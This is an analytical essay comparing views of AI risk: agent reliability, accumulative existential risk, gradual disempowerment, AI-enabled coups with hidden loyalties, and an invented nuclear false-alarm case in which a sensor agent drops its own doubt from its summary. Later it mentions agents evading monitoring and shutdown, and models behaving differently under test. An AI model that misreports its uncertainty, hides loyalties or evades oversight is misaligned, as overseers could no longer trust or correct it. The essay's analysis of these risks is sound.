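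The gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably also limits how employers can use them. Suppose two agents each have 70% accuracy. One always succeeds at the same seven tasks in ten, so an employer can give it only those. The other fails at random on three tasks in ten, so somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan reports that accuracy rose steeply over about two years of models from three leading companies, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

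Unreliable agents can still be formidable. A hacker can often use an agent that fails three times in ten, even though a hospital cannot. In May, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted mounting evidence that agents can work alone, or nearly alone, on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

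Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is harder to assess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI beat elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, but those experiments measured opinions on policy, which participants could change without harming their own interests. The results therefore don't contradict the prediction as worded.

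They made the same prediction about forecasting political events. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that forecasters with strong records still beat the best language models on its ongoing test, but projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

Narayanan's claims about AI's lack of creativity are more tentative. In his July talk, he said he thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that mark great discoveries. He allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas, such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He described his explanations for the gap as hypotheses that still need testing.

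*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from August that concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two months later, *TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on eight open-ended research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so *TasteVal* did not test a whole research project, but it did test the choice of experiments, a large part of the judgement Narayanan expects to remain human.

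### How present harms could add up

Several researchers reject the choice between blaming AI systems and blaming institutions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the concept of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not destroy humanity itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

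One of their causal chains begins with governments that believe there is an AI race. These governments cooperate less, cut corners on safety and invest in autonomous weapons, which makes war more likely and leaves less money and attention for other dangers. Another chain begins with companies that governments struggle to regulate. In February 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

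The early links in these chains are well documented, but the last one, from a more dangerous world to extinction or permanent collapse, is the weakest. By Ord's rough estimates for the next century, the added risk depends heavily on which danger AI makes worse. He put the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, so doubling it would add 0.1 percentage points. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, so raising it by half would add about 1.7 points. His estimate for misaligned AI was 1 in 10. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly leave out AI's benefits, so their account cannot show whether AI raises the total risk.

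In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh provides clear terms for this debate by distinguishing decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms that weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. In her scenario, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and lost rights make one another worse over many years.

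Kasirzadeh's argument depends on harms building up faster than people repair them. This is its weakest point, because societies often do repair them. Banks improved their security after early online fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over its childcare-benefit scandal. She would reply that repair depends on courts, journalists and public trust, which the harms also weaken.

### Losing influence without a revolt

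*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create things. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions that rely on people will lose to those that don't. Each loss makes the next more likely. For example, a company that earns more by replacing staff can lobby for looser rules, and AI-made news and entertainment can make the change seem normal.

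Carvalho makes a similar argument about workers and the rich. Kulveit and colleagues go further and think that even the owners and officials could lose their influence. A chief executive who overruled the company's AI systems would lose money, so competitors and shareholders would push that person aside.

The doubtful step is the claim that people who become unnecessary would also become powerless. They would still have votes and property, and AI systems that did what they were told could warn them what was happening and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues think any country that held back would lose out to its competitors. Narayanan's view of the danger is surprisingly close to theirs. In *What will be left for us to work on?* he says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be catastrophic, whether or not the AI is aligned. He thinks politics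 can prevent this, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that competitive pressure will make political efforts fail.

### Coups that need few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a different kind of takeover, in which people use AI to seize power. Anyone who seizes power by force needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove this check in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that an army later adopts. Or a few people at one company or agency could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning and hacking.

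*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) similarly lists concentration of power, alongside misuse and misalignment, as a route to a very bad outcome. Alignment alone does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey people trying to seize power.

The loyal-army version is least convincing about physical force, because a government would first have to hand over many of its weapons and much of its administration to AI, and other people would have years to object. Sole access also looks hard to keep while competitors catch up within months. Hidden loyalties are harder to dismiss, since plotters could plant them before anyone knew to object.

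Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditors to search for hidden loyalties, and several bodies to share control of the most capable models. The refusals could conflict with Trump's June memorandum, which says no company should be able to prevent the armed forces from using a system they depend on. A government willing to limit itself could avoid the conflict by writing the refusals into its own requirements.

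### One false warning, explained in several ways

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a standoff at sea, and A uses AI agents to process its warnings. The details are invented:

1. B launches a weather satellite. It published a notice beforehand, but A had cut its agents off from foreign websites for fear of hacking.
2. A's sensor agent reports a probable missile. Its working notes mention that it could not look for a launch notice, but its summary leaves this out.
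3. A checking agent relies on the summary and reports that two sources have confirmed the missile.
4. A planning agent recommends moving A's mobile missiles out of their bases. The duty officer has four minutes to decide, and approves.
5. B's agents detect the movement and recommend the same.

If two independent sources each raised a false alarm once in 1,000 launches, both would do so on the same launch about once in a million. Because the checking agent copied the sensor agent, the rate of shared false alarms is one in 1,000 instead.

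| Position | Main explanation | What its holders would fix first |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Engineers let two agents share one source and built in no forced pause | Separate the sources and block any missile movement until both agree |
| Alignment research | Training may have taught the sensor agent that confident reports score well, so it dropped its doubt | Withdraw the agent and find out where else it hides doubts |
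| Security scholarship | Each government feared being second, so it left its officers little time to question the machine | Set up a hotline and a direct exchange of launch notices |
| Risk-factor and accumulative accounts | Years of hacking and forgery had led A to cut its links and disbelieve B's denials | Rebuild channels that both sides trust before the next crisis |
| Gradual disempowerment | A no longer employed enough people who could read the radar for themselves | Keep trained staff with the authority to overrule the agents |
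| AI-enabled coups | The alarm could give one leader emergency powers that obedient agents would carry out | Require several people to authorise such powers and check who can instruct the agents |

The first row extends Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning to military AI, which they exclude. In the security scholars' row, the officer may also feel that the agents made the decision, as Erskine and Miller fear.

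Most of these explanations could be true together, but investigators could separate the first two by replaying the night with a box in the summary for missing information. If the sensor agent filled in the box correctly, the form was probably at fault. If it left the box empty or wrote that nothing was missing, the engineers would have to look at what its training had rewarded.

The repairs can also conflict. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts two theories of accidents. Normal accident theory holds that disasters are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and pass on failures faster than operators can stop them. On this view, adding a third agent to check the other two might create a new way to fail. High-reliability theory holds that organisations can run such systems safely if they keep looking for small errors and let junior staff halt the work, but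 these practices are much harder to follow when the whole crisis lasts four minutes. The theory grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control.

### What would change people's minds

Another accident will probably not settle the argument, because each side could blame whichever it already distrusts, the AI system or the institution. Narayanan and Kapoor would have more reason to reconsider if an agent spent weeks evading access limits, live monitoring and attempts to shut it down, even though the organisation had good controls and had set them up properly. They should also reconsider if AI systems built better successors with little human help and American productivity then grew at 5% a year for several years, against a long-run average of about 2%.

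Alignment researchers would need more than good behaviour in ordinary tests to worry less about dangerous hidden aims. Experiments like the one by Højmark and colleagues would provide better evidence. The case that models have such aims would be much weaker if highly capable models kept their promises regardless of what they believed their graders wanted, and did so when they did not suspect a test. It would be weaker still if agents with wide access worked for years with only small, repairable failures.

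*Gradual Disempowerment* could be tested in a democracy where wages fall sharply as a share of national income. If the government still taxed the owners of AI, paid for schools and gave way to voters on matters the owners cared about, that would count against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The coup researchers would have somewhat less reason to worry if armies adopted AI that refuses unlawful orders and let outsiders test the refusals. Kasirzadeh's account predicts that recovery will get slower, which researchers could check by comparing how long hospitals, banks and election offices take to restore normal service after similar attacks in 2026 and 2031.
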